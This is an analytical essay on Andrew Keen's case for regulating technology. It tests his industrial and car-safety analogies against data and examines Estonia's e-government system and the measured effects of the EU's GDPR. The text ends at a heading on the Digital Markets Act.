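# Andrew Keen on regulating technology and AI, and on Europe as a model

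## Keen's argument from history for regulating technology

Andrew Keen (born around 1960) is a British-American author, broadcaster and former internet entrepreneur who argues that governments must regulate technology companies. He grew up in London, studied history there and political science at Berkeley, and taught at several American universities before going into business. In 1995 he founded Audiocafe, an internet start-up, with money from Intel and the software firm SAP. It folded in April 2000. *The Internet is Not the Answer by Andrew Keen*, a review in Prospect, described the company as a flop and Keen's later writing as affected by resentment.

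Keen then made a career as a critic of the industry. *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007) attacked the enthusiasm for free, user-made content, *Digital Vertigo* (2012) attacked social networks, and *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015) attacked the internet economy as a whole. *How to Fix the Future* (2018) proposed remedies. Keen also hosts *Keen On America*, an interview show with more than 2,500 episodes that was once a TechCrunch production called *Keen On*.

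### From complaint to remedy

In his first two books, Keen mostly diagnosed problems. He argued that when anyone can publish without an editor or a fact-checker, fake news looks as truthful as real news, and that Facebook was an "anti-social network". In his 2015 book he turned from culture to economics. In an interview about it, The Saturday Evening Post's *The Internet Has Failed Us* (2015), Keen said that the internet was hollowing out the middle class and had created new global monopolies. He said that companies such as Uber were destroying protections that workers had won since the Industrial Revolution, among them unions, pensions and the minimum wage. He wanted an "accountable, strong government" to stand up to Silicon Valley, and he invoked Theodore Roosevelt, the American president famous for breaking up industrial trusts. Three years later, Keen built a whole book on this comparison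 with the industrial age.

Keen wrote little in his 2015 book about what governments should do. Neil Brown, a telecoms lawyer, wrote in SCL's *Book Review* (2015) that Keen listed competition law, rigorous tax enforcement, more privacy law and strong unions, but said very little about how any of them would work or which country's law would apply. Chris Witteman, also a telecoms lawyer, summed up the last chapter as "all of the above" in Techdirt's *The Many Confusions Of The Internet Is Not The Answer* (2015): more government oversight, voluntary action by the market, and a "Bill of Responsibilities" for internet users. Witteman also thought Keen naive about legislatures. Keen had written that elected governments exist so that people can shape their society, and Witteman replied that special interests control Congress. Keen came close to agreeing in December 2018, when he said on the Ralph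 Nader Radio Hour that the digital companies are so profitable that "they can buy Congress".

In *How to Fix the Future*, Keen tried to supply the missing programme. He acknowledged that his motives were partly commercial, telling the journalist Noam Cohen in Literary Hub's *How Do We Ever Escape Surveillance Capitalism?* that the market for polemics against Big Tech was nearly saturated.

### The industrial analogy

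Keen argues that the remedies that worked against the harms of industrial capitalism should also work against those of digital capitalism. Industrial capitalism, in his view, did enormous harm in its early generations. Roberts (2018), in *How to Take the Internet Back From the Tech Companies*, cites the book's examples of mills that used child labour, slaughterhouses that sold tainted meat and, much later, the "chrome coffins" of the American car industry. Keen told Mahajan (2019), in *Andrew Keen on How to Fix the Problems Technology has Created*, that people fought back, and that unions and laws protecting workers began to civilise the system in the 1860s and 1870s. He sees comparable harm today in digital capitalism, where a handful of companies dominate their markets and profit by watching their users, and the platforms that hand out casual work offer no security.

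Keen counts five such remedies: regulation, competitive innovation, social responsibility, worker and consumer choice, and education. His publisher describes social responsibility as a duty of business leaders, but Keen, talking to Mahajan, replaced it with "citizen engagement", which puts the duty on citizens instead.

The tools are connected by agency, which Keen defined for Matthews (2018), in *How to Fix the Future*, as "controlling your own fate, shaping your own history". He explains the idea with a pun on Moore's Law, the observation, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, that computing power doubles roughly every eighteen months. Keen's "More's Law", named after Thomas More, who published *Utopia* in 1516, is the principle that people have a civic duty to design their own society. This is a moral demand, so it cannot strictly conflict with a trend in engineering. Keen is objecting to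 an inference that some people draw from Moore's Law, that technology will go where it goes and society can only adapt. He likens that view to Luther's doctrine of predestination and names the technology writer Kevin Kelly as a modern believer.

The parallel is weakest in its claim that the earlier remedies worked. Keen told Mahajan that "we always break the future and then we fix it", but admitted in the same answer that nobody has yet fixed industrial pollution or global warming. He told Cohen that industrialisation led to fascism in Germany and communism in Russia. Britain and America coped imperfectly, with laws on child labour and social insurance that even conservative governments passed when civilisation was, in Keen's words, "on the edge of violence". This history supports the more modest claim that some societies repaired much of the damage, but it doesn't show whether digital technology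 will turn out as industrialisation did in Britain or as it did in Germany.

### Why regulation alone fails

Keen treats regulation as necessary and insufficient. "Nothing will happen without creative regulation," writes Keen, in *A safety belt for the Internet*, an essay from 2018, and in the same year he told Nader that regulation "can only work with the other four categories". (He is not always so careful. According to Singapore Management University's *Fixing the future* (2018), he told an audience there that regulation is "the only way that we can fight back".)

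Keen reasons that law can make competition fair but cannot make anyone compete. If a regulator stops Google from crushing rival search engines, somebody still has to build one, so he tells Europeans that they need an innovative economy as well as good rules. Customers then have to choose the new product and pay for it, because a company that gives its service away will look to make money from its users' data. Keen even suggested to Nader that the law should force companies to charge, though he called the idea "rather surreal". He also thinks some harms are beyond the law's reach, and for compulsive phone use he relies on self-discipline and what parents and teachers can teach.

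Keen also holds that good regulation always stimulates innovation. As evidence, he says the American antitrust case against Microsoft in the late 1990s triggered the wave of web companies that followed. He doesn't argue for that link in the essay, and the spread of cheap broadband is an obvious rival explanation.

### Cars, seat belts and the death rate

Keen's most frequent analogy is the car. In 1965 Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an exposé of dangerous design in American cars. The next year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles, and by 1968 those standards required seat belts. Keen says that the book drew a "collective gasp" from society, and that cars became safer through a combination of regulation, better design, consumer activism, engaged citizens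 and education.

Keen writes in his essay that road deaths rose 38 percent between 1961 and 1965. Federal counts show a rise of about 30 percent, a good part of it because people drove more, so deaths per mile are the better measure. The longest official series, the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), gives a rate of 40 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles for 1907. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 for 1923. By 1966 the rate was about 5.5. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At the 1966 rate, the traffic of 2024 would have killed some 180,000 Americans instead of 39,254.

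That looks like a triumph for the law until one sees how much of the fall came earlier. Between 1923 and 1966, before the Act, the death rate dropped by about 70 percent, or a little under 3 percent a year. Between 1966 and 2025 it dropped by 80 percent, which over the longer stretch also comes to a little under 3 percent a year. (The Council and the government count deaths differently, so the match is rough.)

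One can still make a case for the Act. The rate had crept upwards in the early 1960s, so perhaps the old sources of improvement were exhausted and something had to replace them. But motorways, faster ambulances, better surgery, campaigns against drunk driving and competition from foreign manufacturers all plausibly helped lower the rate too, and their effects can't be separated using a single national rate. The rate also rose 15 percent between 2019 and 2023, by the Council's figures, with federal safety standards still in force.

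The seat belt fits Keen's thesis only in part. Manufacturers fitted belts, but for years most drivers ignored them, as Keen would predict of a rule without education or changed habits behind it. Later laws then accounted for much of the eventual increase in belt use. New York made wearing a belt compulsory in 1984, and nearly every other state followed. This history is much stronger evidence that one regulation was not enough than that regulation in general was not enough.

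Keen's accounts also differ over who deserves the credit for safer cars. The essay puts government regulation first. When he told the story to Nader, he credited a campaigning author, alarmed buyers, and Japanese and German firms that took safety more seriously, and the 1966 Act did not come up. The book, as quoted in DataEthics' *How To Fix The Future According to Andrew Keen*, likewise describes German manufacturers responding to "a new consumer demand for safer vehicles". If the same history can illustrate any of the five tools, it does little to help a government decide which to use first.

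Another difference, which Keen does not discuss, is that a road safety agency can count deaths, while there is no agreed measure of the harm done by surveillance or an addictive feed. A regulator of social media would therefore find it far harder to know whether a rule was working.

### Whether there is time

Keen estimates that a fix takes "a generation or two". For industrial capitalism, he puts it at 50 to 100 years. Cohen asked whether change now comes too fast for that. He quoted the investor George Soros, who had pointed out that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion users and half as long to reach the second. Soros seemed to expect a crisis rather than a smooth transition.

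Keen largely conceded the point, saying Soros might be right. He said the industrial transition had been violent even where it went well, and he expected "some sort of major crisis", perhaps a data breach on the scale of Chernobyl or an online war that turns into a shooting war. "But sometimes you need a good crisis to arrive at good solutions," he said. He added that exploitative products never last, so Facebook wouldn't either.

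This reassurance is odd because it makes the remedy depend on a disaster large enough to provoke reform but small enough to survive. The claim about exploitative products is also doubtful, since Keen's own essay compares the internet to tobacco, fast food and gambling, which have all lasted very well. He gave Mahajan a more direct answer, saying that people can become quicker and smarter and can "slow down the machines a little bit". On that view, regulation gives people time to educate themselves.

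Keen told Nader that within 20 to 25 years algorithms would take over driving and much menial work, and in the long run many jobs in law, accounting and medicine too. By his own estimates, the disruption could arrive as soon as the remedies, or sooner. He also assumed, in the interview with Matthews, that computers would not acquire agency "for a few generations", while saying that he was not technically literate enough to judge. That assumption was safer in 2018 than it is in 2026. The notes to a later episode of *Keen On America*, which do not state Keen's own position, raise the possibility that AI will break the historical pattern by replacing human labour on a massive scale, where earlier technologies complemented it. If that happens, the industrial precedent becomes a much less useful guide to the timetable.

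### What reviewers made of the five tools

Reviewers liked the change of tone. Kirkus Reviews praised Keen's five strategies and the nearly 100 interviews behind them. The historian Marshall Poe accepted the industrial parallel in his introduction to *Andrew Keen, "How To Fix The Future"*, an interview on the New Books Network. The Washington Post, in a short notice that ran in the Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2018), called the book "a courageous attempt" at constructive solutions but found Keen wide-eyed about Singapore and the spelling mistakes inexcusable.

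Reviewers of Keen's *How to Fix the Future* (2018) repeatedly complained about its lack of detail. Roberts thought the book "truly important" but short on specific, on-the-ground ideas, apart from calls to reform data privacy and labour law for gig workers and to discuss a universal basic income. Larry Downes was more critical, writing in a Washington Post analysis that appeared in the Daily Herald as *Can tech fix its own future?* that Keen "wildly oversimplifies the difficulties of designing and enforcing new regulations" for industries that change quickly. John Naughton, in the Guardian, welcomed a "pragmatic optimism" and wrote that Keen "at least" had a programme of what needs to be done. Naughton's phrases come from the selection of praise on the publisher's page for the book, which also quotes Downes but omits his line about oversimplifying.

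Keen's essay supports Downes on one point of law. It does make concrete demands: that the Federal Trade Commission look harder at Google and Amazon, that Congress write a data protection law, and that the law treat platforms as accountable media companies. For that last change, he wants Congress to revisit the "safe harbor" in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which he says lets internet companies escape responsibility for illegal content. That provision covers copyright infringement. The essay never mentions Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which gives platforms broader protection for what users post, so revising the safe harbor alone would leave most of the immunity he objects to in place.

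## Keen's reporting on Estonia's digital state

Keen's most detailed example of a government that uses technology well is Estonia, a Baltic country of about 1.3 million people that regained independence from the Soviet Union in 1991. *Where in the world will you find the most advanced e-government?* (Keen, 2018), an extract from *How to Fix the Future*, describes a state that offers more than 4,000 services online, including voting, taxes, and storage of health and police records. In *How to fix the future, Estonian style*, an essay for the 2018 Engelsberg Seminar, Keen draws on his visit to argue that democracy may come to depend less on privacy than on a new contract between citizens and the state.

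### How the system works

Estonians must hold an electronic identity card. Its chip contains a secret number called a private key, which pairs with a public key that anyone may see. When the holder logs in or signs a document, the chip performs a calculation that requires the private key, and the other party checks the result with the public key.

Agencies, banks and companies keep their own databases, with no central store, and exchange data over an encrypted network called X-Road. Raul Rikk told Canadian MPs, in a hearing published on openparliament.ca, that the state sets the security rules for joining and controls how data move, but does not access the data itself. The network handled 3.87 billion requests between December 2025 and May 2026, with 1,083 organisations connected, according to *What is X-Road?*, a site by the IT firm Nortal.

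Citizens can also log in to a page called the Data Tracker, which lists the organisations that have looked at their data, with the date and a reason.

Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president from 2006 to 2016, likes to explain the system using the example of a blood type record. A doctor might log in with a card and enter a patient's blood type in a health database. If a hospital in another town later needs it for a transfusion, the hospital sends an encrypted request over X-Road. The database checks that the hospital is allowed to ask, replies, and logs the request. If that database has joined the Data Tracker, the patient can see the hospital's request there.

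Ilves told Lifehacker Australia that Estonia put its key data "on the blockchain" in 2007 or 2008. A blockchain used this way stores digital fingerprints of records. If an intruder changes a patient's blood type, the record no longer matches its fingerprint, which exposes the tampering. The fingerprint can't show whether the doctor entered the right blood type in the first place.

### The contract Ilves described

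"Our obsession with privacy is misguided," Ilves told Keen. "The real issue is data integrity." By this he meant that data are authentic and unaltered. He said a stranger who knew his blood type could do him little harm, but one who changed the record of it could kill him. In his view, the state therefore owes citizens a "sovereign guarantee" that their data are genuine, much as it stands behind its currency. Ilves called this a "Lockean contract", after John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people consent to government in return for protection of their rights.

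Keen asked what citizens owe in exchange. Ilves answered that the system is transparent in both directions: the government can examine people's data if it needs to, and people act online under their own names, whether paying tax, ordering medicine or posting an opinion. Keen reports that Estonian newspapers were connecting their comment pages to the ID system, which would end anonymous comments. "Our goal is to make it impossible to do bad things without consequences," Ilves said.

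Blood type is a convenient example because it is among the least sensitive details in a medical file. Merely disclosing a psychiatric history or an HIV diagnosis can do serious harm. Pope (2020), in *Trust and accountability patterns in digital government*, mentions a leak of data about 14,000 people with HIV in Singapore, the other country Keen's essay presents as a pioneer of the new contract.

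A record can be both accurate and confidential, so integrity and privacy don't conflict. Estonia tries to provide both, and Pope reports that patients there can block access to some of their health data. Linnar Viik, one of the architects of the ID card, told Keen that "the government's role is to protect the privacy of its citizens", which is hard to reconcile with what Ilves said.

Estonians also lose their anonymity only when they use services that ask for the card. Keen notes that they remain free to use Facebook and Google. Locke's social contract rests on consent, but the card is compulsory, and the government that guarantees the data also runs the police. Keen concedes that "in a way" the arrangement is "very chilling".

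### The Winston Smith Principle

Keen calls the older view of privacy the "Winston Smith Principle", after the hero of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On this view, a free society needs a private realm, centred on a person's own mind, that the state cannot enter. Keen finds this view in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) and in an 1890 article by the American jurists Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who defended a "right to be let alone" against photographers and newspapers.

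He suggests abandoning the principle because the data already exist. People leave traces with every search and message, and smart homes and cars will add more. In Keen's view, people cannot avoid this, but they can still demand to know what governments and companies do with the data.

Keen misreads *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He writes that Big Brother never colonised the private mind, but by the end, after Room 101, Winston Smith loves Big Brother. In Orwell's story the mind also gives way once the state controls everything around it. The novel therefore supports a stronger case for privacy than the one Keen proposes to abandon.

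Keen's real-world example of Big Brother is China. From 2010, officials in Suining County gave residents points for good civic behaviour and deducted them for traffic tickets or for petitioning higher authorities without permission. A resident's rating affected promotions and access to public housing. Keen forecast that by 2020 a national system would rank individuals by their online data, citing the county scheme, trials with about three dozen local governments and eight companies, and the government's stated goal. This evidence shows what officials wanted, but it only weakly supports the forecast that they would have a single working score by the deadline. Keen still wrote of the "data-engineered caste system in the China of 2020" as though it were certain.

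Estonia and China also have more in common than Keen acknowledges. Both Ilves and the officials in Suining wanted bad behaviour online to have consequences for a named person. Apart from elections and independent courts, the difference Keen relies on is that Estonian law limits what officials may do with the data and lets citizens see when officials access it.

### Private customers, transparent citizens

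Keen's view of privacy changes during the essay. He praises GDPR, the EU's privacy law, for making privacy "the norm", and recommends it to Congress as a model. A few paragraphs later he writes that trying to protect privacy might be "misguided nostalgia". He introduces this as the thinking behind the Estonian and Singaporean systems, but by the end he more or less adopts it himself, though he hedges with "may" and "might". Yet in March 2018 he said in The Next Web's *The digital revolution is letting us down. Here’s how we change that* that he expected privacy to be among "the biggest analog values of the 21st century". In Singapore that spring, as Matthews reported, he called for innovation that respects users' privacy.

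In the essay, Keen argues that GDPR restrains companies but does little about the relationship between governments and citizens, and that people therefore need both privacy law against Google and a contract of mutual transparency with the state.

The legal part of this argument is shaky because GDPR also binds public authorities. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, the official description of the service, cites GDPR and Estonian data protection law as the source of citizens' right to see how agencies have used their data. The feature of the Estonian system that Keen most admires therefore serves a privacy right. It is also hard to see why people should need less privacy from the state than from Google, when only the state can arrest them. Keen would have to answer that citizens can watch the state in return, so his argument depends on how well they can do that.

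### What the designers could tell Keen

Keen learned about the system mainly from people who had built it or governed with it. His interviews are good evidence of what the designers intended and how they justified it, but they can't show how often officials look at data without a good reason, or whether ordinary people ever check. Keen was aware of this limit. He wrote that the policy makers he met had all "drunk the Kool-Aid", and that many ordinary Estonians were indifferent to the system.

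Estonia sells "e-residency", a digital identity that lets foreigners run a business through Estonian online services. The programme's director told Keen that the goal was 10 million e-residents by 2025. Liang (2026), in *Estonia’s e‑Residency programme sees record growth in business creation*, reports that e-residents had formed more than 4,200 companies by September 2026, a record. That figure counts companies rather than e-residents, but a programme with close to 10 million members would presumably produce more than a few thousand companies in a record year.

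Everyone Keen spoke to in Estonia also agreed that the ID system creates trust. He supports this with a 2014 study in which 51 percent of Estonians trusted their government, against an EU average of 29 percent. A single comparison can't show that the ID card caused the higher trust. People who already trusted their government may have been more willing to accept the card, and the Data Tracker can't have affected the 2014 result because it did not exist until 2017.

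More recent evidence is mixed. Sepp (2026), writing in the Estonian parliament's journal and citing a 2025 ministry survey, says that trust in how data are used varies widely. In the same issue, Riigikogu Toimetised (2026) reports a discussion among members of six parties that included both a wish for better services and more security and a fear that privacy would gradually shrink.

### Who looks at the data

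Keen writes that the government "must notify" citizens when it looks at their data, and that "nothing can be done secretly". His best illustration comes from Andres Kütt, then chief architect at the Estonian Information System Authority. Kütt had driven to a lecture in Tallinn to demonstrate the system. When he opened his records, he saw that a police officer had looked him up half an hour earlier, because police in an unmarked car had followed him and noticed his dirty number plate. The system had logged the search, but in Keen's account nobody notified Kütt, who found the entry only because he checked his records.

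Few people are likely to be so diligent. Pope, who also relied on interviews with the teams responsible, reported that the Data Tracker had about 30,000 visits a month in 2020 and thought that such services "feel like 'power user' tools". Luukas Ilves, a former Estonian digital policy official, told Pope that low use doesn't matter much because officials know that audits will expose improper access, so the system deters them even if only 0.01 percent of people ever check. News reports of misuse, such as one about a medical worker who helped a police officer check up on a spouse, also help deter it.

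This kind of deterrence works only if the log covers most of what officials do, and the Data Tracker's log doesn't. Each database owner has to build its own link to the tracker. Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues (2026), in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the government's explanatory memorandum to a draft law, write that joining is still voluntary and that only a small share of databases have done so. They add that people can't easily see who used their data and why, and that this lowers trust in the state. Keen had described the safeguard as already in place eight years earlier, but the draft would only now make joining compulsory for databases on X-Road, with exceptions.

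A scandal arose in 2025 over a register that lets Estonian agencies request data from banks. The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, whose office checks whether the state respects the constitution, investigated the register. Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that agencies made tens of thousands of requests between January 2024 and February 2025, and that Madise found they had been reading account information without a proper legal basis. The Financial Intelligence Unit alone viewed about 2,000 full bank statements that it had no authority to see, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. ERR News' *Newspaper editorials* reports that account holders never knew.

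This is a difficult case for Ilves's ranking of integrity above privacy. The unit obtained unaltered bank statements through the official exchange layer, and the harm came entirely from who was reading them.

The unit suspended its requests, and by August the justice minister had begun work to show the register's queries in the Data Tracker, according to a letter to the minister, *Täitmisregister ja andmejälgija* (2025). ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reported that the finance ministry had drafted a bill to limit access, but that Madise thought it was still unconstitutional. But a watchdog with legal powers uncovered the problem, which citizens could not have found by reading their own logs.

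In an annual report, the Chancellor of Justice of Estonia (2026) warned of "the advance of the surveillance society". The Chancellor, Ülle Madise, argued that the saying "an honest person has nothing to fear" holds only while the rule of law protects everyone's freedom, data registers stay decentralised, and somebody checks that those in power obey the law.

### The 2017 card flaw

Estonia's guarantee of integrity had its hardest test in 2017, just before Keen's book came out, when an international group of researchers found a flaw in the Infineon chips used in Estonian ID cards. The chips generated keys so weak that an attacker could in principle work out a card's private key from its public key. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), this made it theoretically possible to impersonate a cardholder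 and to sign or decrypt documents. The flaw therefore threatened the integrity Ilves had promised. Someone posing as a doctor might have entered a false blood type, and the system would have accepted it as genuine.

About 800,000 cards, held by more than half the population, had the flaw. The digital rights group EDRi (2017) criticised the police for announcing in October that the cards "are completely secure", a month and a half after learning of the problem. In early November the authorities suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards. The repair then went fairly well. Holders could renew their certificates from a home computer, and about 330,000 cards had the update within a month, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

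In IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, Ilves said that millions of cards elsewhere used the same chips, and that Estonia differed only in being open about it. The authority's count of at least a billion affected chips worldwide supports his point. But Estonia depended more on its cards. Close to 5,000 services relied on them, and most no longer accepted a handwritten signature instead. The warning also came from the outside researchers, after the official channels Estonia relied on had failed.

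The cards will need new cryptography again. Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026) reports that the police expect to be ready by 2030 to move to cards that can withstand quantum computers, though they consider existing cards secure. The report followed an American warning that recent AI advances could seriously threaten some encryption systems. Stan's *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026) describes a state plan to number AI agents so that people can let a bot act for them without handing over their entire digital identity.

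### Whether the design transfers

Keen doubted that other countries could simply copy Estonia. He thought it could reinvent itself because the departing Soviet bureaucracy left a vacuum that a young, technically literate generation filled. Ilves gave a similar account on Keen's show (Literary Hub, *Is There Still a Chance Digital Innovation Can Improve Democracy?*). In 1992, income per head was $2,800 in Estonia and $23,000 in Finland. Ilves saw digital technology as a field where Estonia could catch up because nobody else had built much either.

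Size may matter less than this history. Chile's digital identity service had more than nine million users in 2020, several times Estonia's population, and already let them see where their identity had been used to log in. Its managers told Pope that they were "aiming for the Estonian example", but that Chilean government departments were "more like islands", each with its own technology. Even in Estonia, which had X-Road to build on, the Data Tracker's manager said that adding transparency to hundreds of existing data services was much harder than changing the technology. A larger country with older systems would have to do far more of that work before its citizens could see who was reading their files.

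## EU privacy and competition law: Keen's claims and the measured results

Keen's larger example of good regulation, after Estonia, is the European Union. When *How to Fix the Future* came out in 2018, he told Literary Hub that regulation, "particularly from Europe", was the most effectively used of his five tools. He recommended GDPR to Congress as a model, though he also called it "not ideal but it's a beginning". In August 2019 he told Mahajan that European governments were "much more prepared" than the American government, but he expected the Americans to catch up.

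GDPR began to apply only in May 2018 and hardly anyone had measured its effects yet, so Keen was praising its design and the determination of European regulators.

### What Keen took from Vestager

Keen's main European source is Margrethe Vestager, the Danish politician who was EU competition commissioner from 2014 to 2024. According to DataEthics' summary of the book, she told him that completely unfettered markets produce "winner-take-all" companies such as Apple, Amazon and Google, and that an unregulated market does not protect start-ups. Keen told Mahajan that Vestager "didn't idealize government or regulation" and thought the purpose of both was to create a level playing field. She also used the phrase "level playing field" in an interview with Fortune.

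The idea is that a company that owns the dominant search engine can list its own shopping service above its rivals', so a better service loses before customers have compared the two. Forbidding this by law would let customers choose on merit. Vestager also suggested to Keen that people should go back to paying for newspapers, and that entrepreneurs should build products around a guarantee of privacy.

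Margrethe Vestager's powers as competition commissioner were narrower than some accounts of the book imply. Matthews credits her with reining in Apple and Facebook over "tax avoidance and privacy violations". She did order Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple in 2016, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld that order in 2024. But national data protection authorities, not the competition commissioner, enforce GDPR.

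### What GDPR requires

In his Engelsberg essay, Keen summarises GDPR correctly in outline but overstates the breadth of several rights. He writes that companies need a person's "clear and affirmative consent" to process private data. In the official text on EUR-Lex, consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing. A company can also rely on a contract with the user, or on its own "legitimate interests" if the user's interests do not outweigh them. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

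People can have their data erased if, for example, a company no longer needs it or never had a right to it. They can't insist on erasure when the data is needed for free expression, a legal duty, public health or a court case.

The right to move data to another service covers data that a person has provided and that the company processes automatically under consent or a contract. The company must give the person this data in a machine-readable format, but has to send it directly to a competitor only "where technically feasible". It must also respect other people's rights. This complicates Keen's hope that users could take their "social graph", the map of their online connections, to another service, because a list of someone's friends is also data about the friends.

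If hackers steal data, the company normally has 72 hours to tell the authority. It has to tell the people affected only when the theft is likely to put them at high risk. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Keen makes a more serious mistake about ownership. He writes that GDPR is "crystal clear" about who owns people's data on Facebook and Google: "It's ours. Ours alone." A year later, in *Now Is the Time To Fix the Future*, Keen (2019) described the law as giving consumers "ownership of their own online data". Custers and Malgieri (2022) explain in *Priceless data* that nobody can own personal data under EU law. People have rights over data about them, but they cannot sell, waive or transfer those rights.

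A user who agrees to let a social network process her data can withdraw her consent whenever she likes, even after using the service, whereas someone who sells a car can't demand it back. This protects her in a way that ownership would not, but it also makes her data a poor currency. The Law Society of Ireland's *Personal data is not a tradeable commodity, says EDPB* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has said that personal data are not "a tradeable commodity".

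The Board added that data protection should not become a feature people must pay for. This complicates Keen's wish for internet companies to charge users instead of tracking them. If a company lets users choose between paying and being tracked, the consent of those who choose tracking may be invalid because the fee left them no free choice.

### Rights or stability

Keen presents GDPR as a guarantee of a fundamental right. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that EU digital law, including GDPR and the EU AI Act, is not meaningfully rights-based. They say Europe came to value stability because of its history of conflict between states, and that its digital rules are mainly tools for managing risk and holding a fragmented union together, with the language of rights giving them legitimacy. They dispute the idea that any country that cares about rights should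 copy Europe, a view they associate mainly with the legal scholar Anu Bradford and her book *Digital Empires* (2023). They do not claim that the American approach is better.

This claim has some merit. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports that the European Commission proposed GDPR's predecessor in 1990 because it feared that differing national privacy laws would hinder the internal market. GDPR protects both the free movement of data within the EU and the rights of individuals.

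But Hoofnagle and colleagues also provide the material for a good reply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a separate right to the protection of personal data and requires an independent authority to oversee it. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the agreement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, because American law did not protect the data well enough. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, describes the friction between jurisdictions that followed. It would be strange for a court to use rights to disrupt transatlantic business if they were only cover for keeping things running smoothly, so GDPR seems to serve both a market and a right.

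Mei and Sag are more convincing when they argue that the case for copying EU rules needs evidence. A sincere commitment to rights would not be a good enough reason for Congress to adopt GDPR if the law did little to protect privacy or caused too much harm elsewhere.

### Did websites track people less?

The best evidence of a privacy gain comes from Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*. They counted trackers, software that follows users from site to site, on 294 websites between May 2017 and December 2019. Some sites were European and subject to GDPR, and the others served as a control group.

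Miller and colleagues credit GDPR with reducing the average number of trackers on European sites by four, or 15 percent, compared with what it would otherwise have been. The average still rose by about six, from 16.6 before GDPR to 22.8 afterwards. But on the other sites it rose by about ten, from 9.3 to 19.4. With the same increase, the European sites would have averaged about 27.

This is why a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. It shows that something changed and roughly when, but the result includes the effects of everything else that happened at the same time. Using a control group removes the influences that both groups share, but it still assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. That assumption could fail here if the non-European sites, which started with far fewer trackers, were simply catching up. The researchers tested the trends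 before GDPR and found that the assumption probably holds. GDPR also covers foreign sites when they handle Europeans' data, so it may have reduced tracking in the control group too, which would make the estimate too low.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from about one tracker to seven, and in a larger sample of nearly 30,000 sites it was only about one. The law had the largest effect on trackers that collect and share personal data, and a limited effect on advertising trackers.

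*Clash of the Trackers* (2019) cites a study of 1,200 popular EU websites before and after GDPR that found no significant general change in the presence of outside companies. The research that *Global Web, Local Privacy?* reviews found fewer trackers and less exchange of user identifiers between companies, but little change in the overall structure of the tracking business. GDPR seems to have reduced tracking modestly, well short of the "entirely new ecosystem for privacy and data" that Keen described.

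### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the app store for Android phones, from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47 percent.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of total usage, so their disappearance matters less than it appears to. The shortage of new apps is more worrying because developers can't easily predict which ones will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps. They leave out any privacy benefit that users don't notice and assume that the missing apps would have been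 as good, on average, as the rest.

This study has no proper control group. The researchers compared developers in the EU with developers in six distant countries, including Japan and India, and found similar exit rates everywhere, so either GDPR affected apps worldwide or something else caused the exits.

In *Response* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, computer scientists at Oxford, conclude that the study mostly measured Google's purge of outdated and low-quality apps. The number of apps on Google Play fell by more than 116,000 in a single day in March, well before GDPR applied, while the number in Apple's store held almost steady that spring.

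This objection is strong against the figure for exits but weaker against the fall in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that new arrivals also roughly halved in Apple's store, where Google's policies can't be the reason. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So GDPR probably did discourage some new apps, but 47 percent isn't a reliable measure of how many.

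The same study found some benefit for privacy. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 percent to 44 percent, though part of that decline had started before GDPR.

### Who paid, and who was fined

Keen hoped regulation would weaken the technology giants, but GDPR may have worked against that goal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises several economic studies. One found that GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent and hit smaller firms disproportionately. Another found that websites moved their business to the large suppliers that could best afford to comply. Hoofnagle and colleagues had expected something similar. They argued that the law favours companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms in the background, and Google and Facebook have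 more direct users than almost any other company.

EU firms reduced the data they stored by 26 percent relative to American firms. An economist may count that as a lost input, but it is an aim of GDPR, which requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need.

Enforcement became more serious. In 2017 the French authority fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could then impose. By April 2022 European authorities had issued 1,054 fines under GDPR worth more than €1.6 billion, according to figures cited by Janßen and colleagues. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. By January 2025 the law firm DLA Piper put the total at about €5.9 billion. Regulators were clearly willing to act, but the rising total could reflect stricter enforcement, more violations or both.

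### Google and the Digital Markets Act

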